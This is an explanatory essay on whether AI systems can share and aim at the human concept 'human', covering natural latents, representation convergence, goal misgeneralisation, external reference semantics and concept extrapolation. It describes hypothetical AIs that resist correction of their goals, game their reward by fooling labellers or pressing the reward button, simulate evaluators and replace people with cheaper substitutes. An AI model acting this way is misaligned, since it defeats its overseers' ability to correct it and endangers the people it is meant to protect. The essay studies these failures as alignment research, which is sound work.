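Children often learn a word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell argue in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) that this would be impossible if children considered every category that fits the examples. Suppose a child's view of the world consists of a million yes-or-no signals. Each labelled example only halves the number of possible categories, so the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore have a short list of candidate categories before they hear the word, and different children's lists must be similar, or people could not understand each other.

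On this view, a definition only helps a listener find a category they already have. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* points out that if "human" meant "mortal featherless biped", we could not identify anyone as human until we saw them die. But children all have human brains, so how easily they learn words is weak evidence about machines.

A second argument applies to any learner that makes predictions. Much of a dolphin's anatomy has a common cause in its DNA. As *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* explains, seeing a blowhole makes it more likely that an animal has flippers, but if you already know the animal is a dolphin, the blowhole tells you nothing more about its flippers. A category like "dolphin" also predicts features that nobody used to form it, which is why the student in Millikan's example can learn about frogs by dissecting one. The category "finned animals that swim" predicts much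 less. Aristotle separated whales and dolphins from fish more than two thousand years before anyone knew about evolution.

According to the essay, other groupings are useful too. The category "tree", for instance, covers separate lineages that evolved the same shape. A learner that only had to avoid bumping into people might likewise do well with a category based on shape.

### When can one learner's concept be translated into another's?

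Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when two learners' concepts must match. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X1 and X2. Each model also contains a latent, a hidden variable that the learner uses to explain the observations. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell assume two things about both models:

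- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give every combination of X1 and X2 the same probability.
- **Mediation:** once we know the latent Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).

Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies a third condition:

- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

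A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. We can measure it precisely from a small region at either end, so it satisfies redundancy. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules at one end from the exact positions and speeds of those at the other, so it also satisfies mediation.

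A natural latent is sufficient because Bob's latent has to account for everything the two ends of the container have in common. If Alice's latent is temperature, both ends carry that information, so Bob's latent must contain it, perhaps along with much else. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X1 as his latent. Mediation would hold, since X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be computable from X1 alone. Bob could also have chosen X2, so her latent must be computable from X2 alone as well.

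Real observations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly. In the July 2026 post *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, two people watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, and the intended natural latent is what the room contains. One percent noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation with an error of e, and Alice's satisfies redundancy with an error of r for each observation, then knowing his latent leaves at most e + 2r bits of uncertainty about hers.

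The paper's worked example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this. The two majorities nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair, so the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

### Two observations of one body

For a similar example with "human", suppose Alice and Bob study a population in which half the bodies are human and half are adult dogs. For each body they have a photograph of a foot, X1, and a recording of the voice, X2. Either one shows whether the body is human, so "human" satisfies redundancy.

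But it fails mediation, because children have small feet and high voices. Suppose that half the humans are children, and that either the foot or the voice reveals whether a human is a child. Once we know that a body is human, the foot still gives us one bit of information about the voice. Half the bodies are human, so the average mediation error is 0.5 bits. The natural latent is a finer variable whose three values are adult human, child and dog. With more detailed observations, it would be finer still. Two cells from the same body share nearly all of one person's DNA, so a latent that explained everything they have in common would come close to identifying the person.

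Bob can still work out "human" from the finer variable, because anything we can compute from a natural latent also satisfies redundancy. But the same is true of "mammal", "primate", "child" and "this particular person". The theorem guarantees that Bob can work out all of them, but it doesn't single out "human", so the qua problem returns.

A learner has to compare many bodies to find the category "human". *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* sketches this step for teacups. One teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so its shape is roughly a natural latent over observations at different times, and the word "teacup" refers to a cluster of such shapes. Wentworth and Lorell tested the clustering step on a standard set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers, running the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run reduced the uncertainty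 about its cluster in the other from about 1.57 bits to 0.22 bits.

The two runs found nearly the same categories, but both used the same four measurements, the lengths and widths of petals and sepals. Wentworth and Lorell say that the choice of features is probably the biggest gap in their teacup model. That choice could decide the borderline cases of "human". A learner that clustered data about cells would have no reason to group an emulation with people, while one that clustered conversations would have no reason to separate them.

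### Have trained networks converged?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Shi, Han and colleagues explain the main test in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). Researchers take a set of pictures with captions. For each pair, they list the pictures a vision model represents as most similar to the picture, and the captions a language model represents as most similar to the caption. They count how many pairs appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as models became more capable.

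Some of the apparent similarity is due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on common measures even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for this, Gröger et al. randomly shuffled which examples were paired across networks and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, scores on measures that compare the whole arrangement of examples mostly stopped rising with network size. Examples still had similar neighbours across networks, but their distances from those neighbours differed.

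Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may have removed the wider trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of -0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead of the best match. They conclude that wider convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers evidence from a network of links that connects all the examples by the shortest total distance. This largely repeats the nearest-neighbour evidence, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two models shared joined an example to its nearest neighbour.

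The agreement between neighbours may also be coarse. Shi and colleagues report that when *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used larger sets of examples but kept the same number of neighbours, the overlap collapsed. They attribute at least part of this to the finer comparisons a larger set requires. The ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a nurse might show any kind of medical work in a set of a thousand, but might all show nurses in the same pose in a set of a million. Coarse agreement is enough to separate people from furniture, but it may not be enough to separate embryos from embryo models.

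Networks may also be similar because engineers build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Untrained networks haven't learned any concepts, so a high score on this measure is poor evidence of shared ones. Chance can also inflate this measure, as Gröger and colleagues found, so the comparison doesn't prove that training makes networks' concepts less alike.

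*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging towards. Landau and Keren think some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations. The best-supported finding is that capable models have partly similar measures of similarity, which is S in the cluster rule. They could still use different thresholds, t, and so draw the boundary of "human" in different places. The models learned from text and photographs made by people, so they may have picked up our categories from us rather than from the structure of the world.

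### Electrons, values and humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, because any good predictor of the world has to model them. He expects different learners to agree less about actions and what can be done with things, and least about what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals.

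His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and an AI that never experiences effort might have no such category. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky thinks human values are also heavily reflective.

Others have replied that an AI has to model people's internal workings to predict what they do. It could therefore learn what people find easy or valuable just as it learns about electrons, by studying them from outside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can, in turn, understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. Neither argument implies that an AI would use our concepts in its own reasoning. Similarly, an anthropologist can predict which foods a community considers unclean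 without classifying food that way in their own life.

Most accounts of "human", like accounts of electrons, seem to rest on facts that do not depend on who is asking. Whether a body has human parents or human DNA is such a fact. So is whether a being can reason or remember its past, although an AI might find this harder to establish. Consciousness is less clear, because people may understand it mainly from their own case.

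The boundary of "human" depends more on people's values when they use the word for those who deserve protection, or for "us". Phillips's participants found it fairly natural to call a kind alien a true human, and learning biology, however thoroughly, would not lead a learner to that use. Marriage also depends partly on values. Everyone can agree on what a couple signed and when, yet after an annulment a Catholic priest may say that they were never married, while their friends say that they were. Similarly, an AI could agree with us about every fact concerning an embryo or an emulation and still draw the boundary of "human" elsewhere, because people draw it partly by what they care about.

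### Cases that the data do not contain

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the data. Suppose Alice labels things by human ancestry and Bob labels them by whether they have a human kind of mind. If everything in their data has both features or neither, their labels always match, so each set of labels is a perfect translation of the other. The same holds for any other rule that fits the data.

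Then someone builds the first whole-brain emulation. Alice's label excludes it, and Bob's includes it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to the probabilities Alice and Bob shared, under which emulations had no chance of existing.

Giving emulations a small chance helps very little, because the theorem weights each case by its probability. If one in a million beings with human minds were an emulation, Bob's label would leave at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, so by the theorem's measure the labels would agree almost perfectly. Yet a powerful system could later produce such rare beings in large numbers. Small errors can also matter a great deal when the subject is people. An error of 0.12 bits, as in the coin example, would allow two yes-or-no labels to differ in about 1.6 percent of cases if they differed equally often in each direction, which is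 about 130 million of eight billion people.

The approximate version of the theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail when two learners' predictions about the data differ even slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a channel is meant to carry a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, so her natural latent is the whole message. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and its output is unrelated to its input, so his natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2^50. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million, yet their latents have nothing in common.

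The post suggests that the measure may be at fault, since Alice and Bob expect different things to happen. Two systems trained on similar data might never differ so sharply. But the example also shows that a small amount of evidence can change a learner's natural latents. Fifty bits is less than a short sentence can carry, and a reliable report that emulations exist could similarly lead an AI to represent minds and bodies with separate variables, where it previously needed only one.

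A system that knows more than we do is also likely to make different predictions. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one reader hoped that an AI could keep learning while people translated its updated concepts back into their own. One of the paper's authors replied that such updates would probably run into this weakness, although other versions of the theory might avoid it. He also warned that anyone trying to apply these results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". The same reader noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors cannot determine, which may include whether an emulation is conscious.

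More data could settle many factual disagreements. If Alice and Bob lived among emulations, both would soon need one variable for ancestry and another for minds, and each could translate the other's variables. They would then agree on what every emulation was made of, where it came from and how it would behave. Alice could still reserve the word "human" for beings with human ancestors while Bob used it for anything with a human mind, and they would predict the world equally well.

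## Can a system be made to aim at the kind and not at its own description of it?

An AI system's concept of "human" might refer to exactly the same beings as ours, and the system might still fail to protect them. Its behaviour depends on the criterion it uses to recognise humans, and non-humans may also meet that criterion. Putnam's Oscar would likewise have called a glass of XYZ "water", although his word referred only to H2O.

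This gap between reference and criterion does little harm while a system only sorts things that already exist. Suppose its criterion wrongly accepts one non-human thing in a million. That would be almost perfect for counting people in photographs. But a system that can build things also affects what there is to classify. If the things it wrongly accepts take fewer resources to make than people, it could make them in enormous numbers. Most of what it counted as human would then not be human, even though its criterion had not changed.

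The same gap appears in simple video games. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that researchers trained by rewarding it only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. We could say that its goal referred to the coin and it looked in the wrong place, or that its goal had always been the end of the level, but it would miss the coin in either case.

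Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent but pursues something that only accompanied the intended goal in training. To show that the agent isn't just bad at the game, they have to measure what it does instead. In one game from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably giving too much weight to collecting them. The results suggest that agents that did badly at the intended goal were still skilful enough to pursue the wrong one.

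Developers may be able to predict some of these substitutions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It presents a method for predicting an agent's behaviour from its training, and the predictions fit the results well.

### Replacing people with something cheaper

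In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes what might happen if a very powerful system drew the boundary of "human" somewhere we would find bizarre. He assumes that people build agents so capable that we have almost no bargaining power against them. He also assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis fails badly, so that nobody can translate human concepts accurately into the agents' terms.

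An agent with the goal of keeping humans around would then keep around whatever fit its own category "human". It would replace us with members of that category that we would not call human but that used fewer resources or suited its other goals better. Telling the agent to do what we meant would not help, because that instruction would not translate either. Wentworth says this argument is simplified, and that in a more realistic version an accurate translation exists but is very long in the agent's terms, so developers would need great precision to get it right.

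Wentworth offers this mainly to explain Yudkowsky's pessimism, and he gives the premise about alien concepts a probability of only about 10 to 20 percent. Yudkowsky replied that he has a separate worry that developers may be unable to make a trained system aim at what a good translation refers to, even if such a translation exists. Wentworth shares this doubt about current training methods and places his hopes in other techniques, such as redirecting the process a system uses to search for plans.

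Replacement does not require alien concepts, however. Lifelike robots would probably meet a criterion for "human" learned from photographs, and brain emulations might meet one learned from text. The argument requires only that something that takes fewer resources than a person meets the criterion, and that the system has both the power and a reason to save resources.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list several ways an AI could care about people wrongly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might copy everyone's brain into a simulation, where the first person to master it would rule the rest until the stars died out. Or it might preserve humans but edit them to suit its other preferences, as people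 might preserve nature but remove the parasites that cause agony.

These examples go wrong in different ways. The nematode paradise comes from a concept of "people" that is too broad, while the simulation is a disaster mainly if copying a brain does not preserve the person or if life there is terrible. The edited humans would still be human on an ancestry reading, at least until their lineage split off. Even a concept that referred to exactly the right kind would not prevent that outcome, because the goal must also specify how members of the kind live. Yudkowsky and Soares present these examples as illustrations, not predictions, because they do not expect an AI to care about people even this much.

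They accept that people might one day build an AI whose goal refers to humanity and what humans are trying to do, without listing every human preference. But they think this is unrealistic for systems that developers train without understanding how they work.

### Concepts learned from human text

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons to be less worried. Current models learn from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so they have to learn early what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "harmlessness". A model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks that learning the concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

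He contrasts this with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors aim directly at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model has a concept of "human" long before anyone trains it to protect humans.

Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, also complains that pessimists treat bizarre behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behaviour in such situations as a sign that it is easy. He points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet many are reliable enough for practical use.

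This comparison works better for sorting pictures than for choosing what to build. A classifier is reliable if it handles most of the pictures it receives, but a system that searches for whatever meets its criterion with the fewest resources is in effect searching for things the criterion wrongly accepts. Carlsmith grants that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power would produce a nearly worthless world. He proposes that developers instead build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to deceive or overpower people. Such a system would not be trying to maximise the number of humans, so it would have less reason to look for substitutes.

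Refusing to harm humans still depends on recognising them. A system whose criterion left out some unusual people might let them die while still obeying its rule, because it would not classify them as human. But this error would affect people near the boundary, whereas a system that replaced people with something that needed fewer resources could eliminate everyone.

Carlsmith's evidence is also stronger for ordinary people than for borderline entities. A model can learn from human writing that a nurse is human and a chair is not, but the writers have not settled whether an emulation is human. He expects the motives of future systems to remain strange in some ways, and thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people.

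### A goal as a hypothesis

Putnam's Archimedes was ready to doubt his own tests for gold. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed building a similar attitude into an AI's goals. In this design, which he called external reference semantics, the content of a goal is a set of hypotheses about something outside the system, and the system can discover that they are wrong.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to "Friendliness", meaning behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them. For the goal of preserving humans, the three ways he thought a system might describe its own goal would look like this:

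1. Preserve whatever is stored under the label "human".
2. Preserve whatever fits this description: has a human face, talks, has a pulse, and so on.
3. Preserve humans, who probably fit this description.

A system that aims at whatever fits its stored description of humans could replace that description with one of bacteria and then succeed easily. Yudkowsky calls this wireheading, because the system meets its measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to track.

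The second goal avoids that failure, since a world full of bacteria would not fit the original description. But the system would resist improvements to that description. Suppose it leaves out people who cannot speak, and programmers try to add them. Under the existing description, the change would only divert resources to things that are not human, so the system would have a reason to prevent it.

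With the third goal, the system would treat the programmers' correction as information about humans. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a calculation that we can adapt to a system deciding whether an entity, X, is human. The system starts out 90 percent confident that X is human. It expects programmers to say that X is human fairly often if it is, and to object nearly always if it is not. The table divides 100,000 imagined cases using these probabilities.

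| | Programmer says "human" | Programmer says "not human" | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is human | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is not human | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer says "human", the system can ignore the other two columns. X is human in 72,000 of the remaining 72,100 cases, so the probability that X is human rises from 90 to 99.86 percent. If the programmer says "not human", it falls to 0.1 percent (9 in 9,009). If the programmer says nothing, it still rises, to 95.24 percent, because the programmer is more likely to speak up when X is not human.

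The calculation relies on the programmer's ability to recognise humans. Suppose instead that the 10,000 non-human cases are perfect copies, which the programmer calls human 80 percent of the time, the same rate as for real people. The programmer would then answer "human" for 72,000 humans and 8,000 copies. The probability that a case is human would stay at 90 percent after that answer, so the system would have learned nothing from it.

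Uncertainty about the description also gives the system a reason to keep accepting corrections from its programmers. In Yudkowsky's example, a plan has a 90 percent chance of preserving everything that fits the description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being correct, so the plan has an 81 percent chance of preserving humans. This doubt usually doesn't affect which plan the system chooses, because it applies equally to every plan. But a plan that cut the system off from its programmers would also remove the chance to correct the description, so the system would have a reason to avoid it even without a separate rule requiring obedience. This reason weakens as the system becomes more confident in the description, even if that confidence is misplaced.

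Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough, because unless designers are very careful, the goal will become a proxy for whatever signals can change it. A system could end up trying to preserve whatever programmers call "human", and then make them use the word more often. In one of his imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the next, the programmer has added a higher goal of satisfying him, so the AI plans to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. A third version accepts his correction, but has already transformed the Midwest. Only the fourth, which has better external reference and practice at caution, asks him before acting.

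Nothing in this design connects a thought directly to its object. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if a system tries to follow a concept to the thing it refers to, it will only find another mental image. External reference means that the system treats its description and the thing described as separate, and revises the description when evidence counts against it. This could give the system something like Oscar's intention to use "water" for the same stuff as the samples. But it would not determine whether, for "human", "the same" means the same species or the same sort of mind.

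The system also needs to believe that programmers know what humans are, and in Yudkowsky's example it gets this belief from the programmers. He admits this is circular but does not think the circularity defeats the approach. People rely on experts in a similar way, though they can usually compare one expert with another.

Yudkowsky imagined programmers designing a goal system with explicit beliefs about its own goals. Developers of today's networks would have to produce such beliefs through training, which rewards a network's behavior regardless of what its goals refer to.

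### Why labels favour what people will call human

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* compares a difficulty in teaching goals by example to a child looking at an adult's finger when the adult points at the moon. Suppose we want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI learns from which objects made her press the button.

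Several events lead from the strawberry to the label. The strawberry grows on a farm, someone puts it on the pedestal, and a second person sees it, decides that it is a strawberry and presses the button. We want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the later steps predict the label better. If the second person slips and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the pressure on the button can explain the label, though no fact about strawberries can.

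An AI that had learned to predict when the button would be pressed could later make a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that pressed the button. Adding a third person to watch for such tricks wouldn't solve this, because the AI could fool that person too.

The same difficulty arises with "human". Suppose labellers mistake 10 wax figures for people in a set of 1,000 photographs and label the rest correctly. A network that identified humans perfectly would disagree with 10 labels, while one that predicted the labellers' judgments would match all 1,000. If "human" refers to a natural kind, the network should exclude the wax figures, but training would count each exclusion as an error.

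In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this. They study how to train an AI to answer questions honestly when its trainers cannot observe the truth. They call an answer honest if the AI considers it the most probable one. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable.

The first result concerns evaluators who make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that performs optimally by the evaluator's standards, both in training and in new situations, is an evaluation simulator. The second result concerns evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training may then produce either an honest agent or a simulator. So removing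 every wax figure from the photographs would remove the reward for copying labellers' mistakes, but it would not guarantee that the network had learned "human" rather than "looks human to a labeller".

The second result shows only that failure is possible. A network might still learn the simpler concept, and the visible difference between people and furniture is much simpler than labellers' psychology. The result also doesn't rule out developers choosing between agents by examining how they work inside. But Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. The question "Is this emulation human?" may not refer clearly to any one variable, so even an honest system might have no single belief to report.

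### Staying close to the examples and asking questions

One remedy is to have a system achieve its goal in ways that closely resemble its examples. Arbital suggests that if people always bought the strawberry from a certain supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand from the same shop and would have no reason to make a plastic one. A system that had to keep humans alive could similarly count as human only beings who were born, grew up and lived much as the people in its examples did.

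This caution is dangerous if the system also uses it to decide whom it may harm, because people with rare bodies or unusual lives would be the first to lose protection. Designers could avoid this by using two boundaries, so that the system counts only clear cases towards a target but avoids harming anything that might be human. A cell culture or a robot would then never replace a person, and a person who looked unlike the examples would still be safe. However, the two boundaries do not determine which to save when the system cannot save both a clear case and a doubtful one.

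If a system notices that its examples fit both "strawberry" and "thing that people take for a strawberry", it could also ask people which one to aim for. Arbital points out that the system must describe the alternatives instead of testing them, because if it makes a plastic strawberry and the observer presses the button, the test will seem to confirm that plastic strawberries count. A lifelike copy of a person could pass in the same way, though most people would reject it if the system explained what it was.

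A system has to detect that there is more than one possibility before it can ask which is meant. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine thinking, includes a game in which players see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 participants thought that 41 was likely to belong. Every model accepted it in every run because all the numbers were odd. People seemed to hedge between that rule and the possibility that the numbers had to be in the teens or thirties. *CogGym* presents this as one of the most severe disagreements between people and models, not a typical case. But a model that settled just as quickly on "has human parents" as the meaning of "human" would not identify any ambiguity to ask about.

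The questions also have to reveal what matters. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one, a genocide is happening in a country that rarely appears in the news. If the pictures don't show it, she may rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few news pictures show mass graves and she ranks that world low, the AI may learn only that she wants genocides to stay out of the news. Similarly, she couldn't tell from pictures of healthy bodies whether the people were conscious.

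Designers could also restrict the concept itself, for example by forbidding the network to use its knowledge of the labeller when it classifies a strawberry. But a capable network might find complicated properties of the object that amounted to a hidden model of the labeller, since these would still predict the labels best. According to Arbital, the problem may still be solvable. Designers might limit how complicated the concept can become, or detect when ideas about the labeller enter it. Arbital proposes testing such methods on a small model in which the labeller makes regular mistakes and the system can learn to press the button itself.

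### Stretching a concept to cover new things

Wentworth uses the name "the pointers problem" for the more general question of what the things in a person's picture of the world correspond to, in reality or in an AI's picture of it. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, but they have to infer happiness, as they do ancestry and consciousness. To serve people's wishes, an AI would need to know what these inferred things are, and it could not learn that from people's estimates of them alone.

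Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to a concept that a person's wish depends on. If there are no ghosts, no change in the world can satisfy a wish for ghosts to be happy. In other cases, several things correspond to the concept. For example, an AI that knows about emulations may represent ancestry and minds separately, and "human" could refer to either. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents addresses part of this problem, but it does not determine which of the AI's variables a person's wish about "humans" should apply to.

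The mathematician Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases in which a concept that worked in one picture of the world breaks down in another. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes cases ranging from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes so deep that it is unclear what to do with the old concept. A person with an artificial leg is like the repainted car, while an emulation is much closer to the other extreme.

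Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) have since tested a method for less extreme cases in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The method uses labelled examples in which two features always occur together, and new, unlabelled examples in which one feature sometimes appears without the other. The paper defines concept extrapolation as using both sets to classify the new examples by the intended feature.

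The labels don't determine which feature was intended, so ACE trains two or more classifiers that all fit the labels. It then finds the new examples on which the classifiers disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. If the old data contained only ordinary people and furniture, for example, one classifier might learn to track bodies and another to track minds. After training, a person can choose between the classifiers with a few additional labels.

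Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on photographs of birds in which the type of bird usually, but not always, matched the background. With ordinary training, a classifier identified the type of bird correctly in 84.7 percent of test pictures. With the better of two settings, one of ACE's classifiers identified the bird in 92.8 percent, and the other identified the background in 90.7 percent, although ACE had received labels only for the birds. Accuracy for the most difficult combination rose from 51.1 to 70.9 percent.

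Another experiment resembles the strawberry problem more closely. A system has to tell real successes, such as a diamond that is still in its vault, from cases where someone has tampered with the measurements. On one of the two benchmarks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method. On the other, it clearly beat the simpler methods but lost to the best method, which looks for evidence of tampering. ACE did not use the separate measurements that this method relies on, so it might be useful against tampering that leaves no trace.

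ACE needs an estimate of how often the intended concept and its rivals give different labels in the new data, and it does worse when the estimate is too high. Its classifiers may also learn to differ on some irrelevant feature. For "human", the method also needs examples that have some of the features but not others, and nobody can yet collect photographs or records of emulated people. Developers could write imaginary examples, but they would have to think of the right ones. Even then, the method would only separate the candidate concepts, and someone would still have to choose among them.

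### If there is no single kind to defer to

External reference works best when there is a fact for the system to discover. A programmer's answer can be evidence about gold because gold has a nature that does not depend on the answer. But if people's use of "human" has not settled whether the word includes emulations, a programmer who calls an emulation "human" is not reporting an existing boundary. The system could still raise its probability to 99.86 percent, but no fact would make its conclusion correct or incorrect.

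Yudkowsky hoped that a well-designed system would reach much the same goals whichever team built it, because it could correct the team's mistakes. Such correction might work for mistaken beliefs about consciousness or ancestry. But two teams, like Alice and Bob, could agree on every such fact and still extend "human" to different cases.

However, a system may not have to settle the boundary before it acts. Suppose it is unsure whether to preserve beings with human ancestry or beings with human minds. The table compares three plans by how many of the people now alive each would preserve under each interpretation.

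| Plan | "Human" means human ancestry | "Human" means a human mind |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people alive and conscious | Everyone | Everyone |
| Copy their minds and let the bodies die | No one | Everyone, if a copy continues the person |
| Keep their bodies alive but permanently unconscious | Everyone | No one |

The first plan does at least as well as the others on both interpretations, because conscious people have human ancestry as well as human minds. A system that gave some weight to both interpretations would have no reason to replace people with copies or unconscious bodies, unless doing so used fewer resources and it gave enough weight to saving them. Its designers could prevent this by requiring it to satisfy both interpretations whenever it can.

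This policy protects people who already exist, but it can't settle every later question. If emulations existed and electricity ran short, the system might have to choose between them and people with bodies. It would also have to decide whether heavily gene-edited descendants counted as survivors of humanity. Refusing ever to extend the concept would also be a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares include among their bad outcomes an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much wiser they become.

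Armstrong thinks an AI would have to learn to extend people's values to new cases much as people do. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he imagines an AI that runs a company and is supposed to increase its share price. The AI starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans them and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only such bears, which bring them status and are excellent companions.

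Most people have no ready opinion about such bears. Armstrong says they are not human, but he would want to know whether they can suffer and what they prefer. He compares them to pets, while someone else might think first of slavery. He admits that people's conclusions may depend on which comparison comes to mind or how they heard the story, but he thinks they usually reach sensible conclusions when they have to act on them. The history of dehumanisation is a reason to doubt this. Armstrong also grants that people are more likely than AIs to extend their values in actively evil directions.

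Courts also extend old principles to new cases, and some researchers want AI systems to learn from cases in a similar way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises a current version of this approach in which experts vary one chosen feature of a case, such as someone's age. The experts decide in advance which differences matter, and may leave out those that matter to other groups. If biologists wrote the cases about "human", they might vary ancestry but not consciousness. The paper favours letting the model explore which differences most people consider important.

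But a model that explores those differences also chooses which cases people see and in what order. People may be more willing to call an emulation human after reading about an emulated child begging not to be deleted than after reading about a company running a million copies of one employee. If their answers depend on what they have just read, a model that asks them where the boundary of "human" lies will also influence where they put it.
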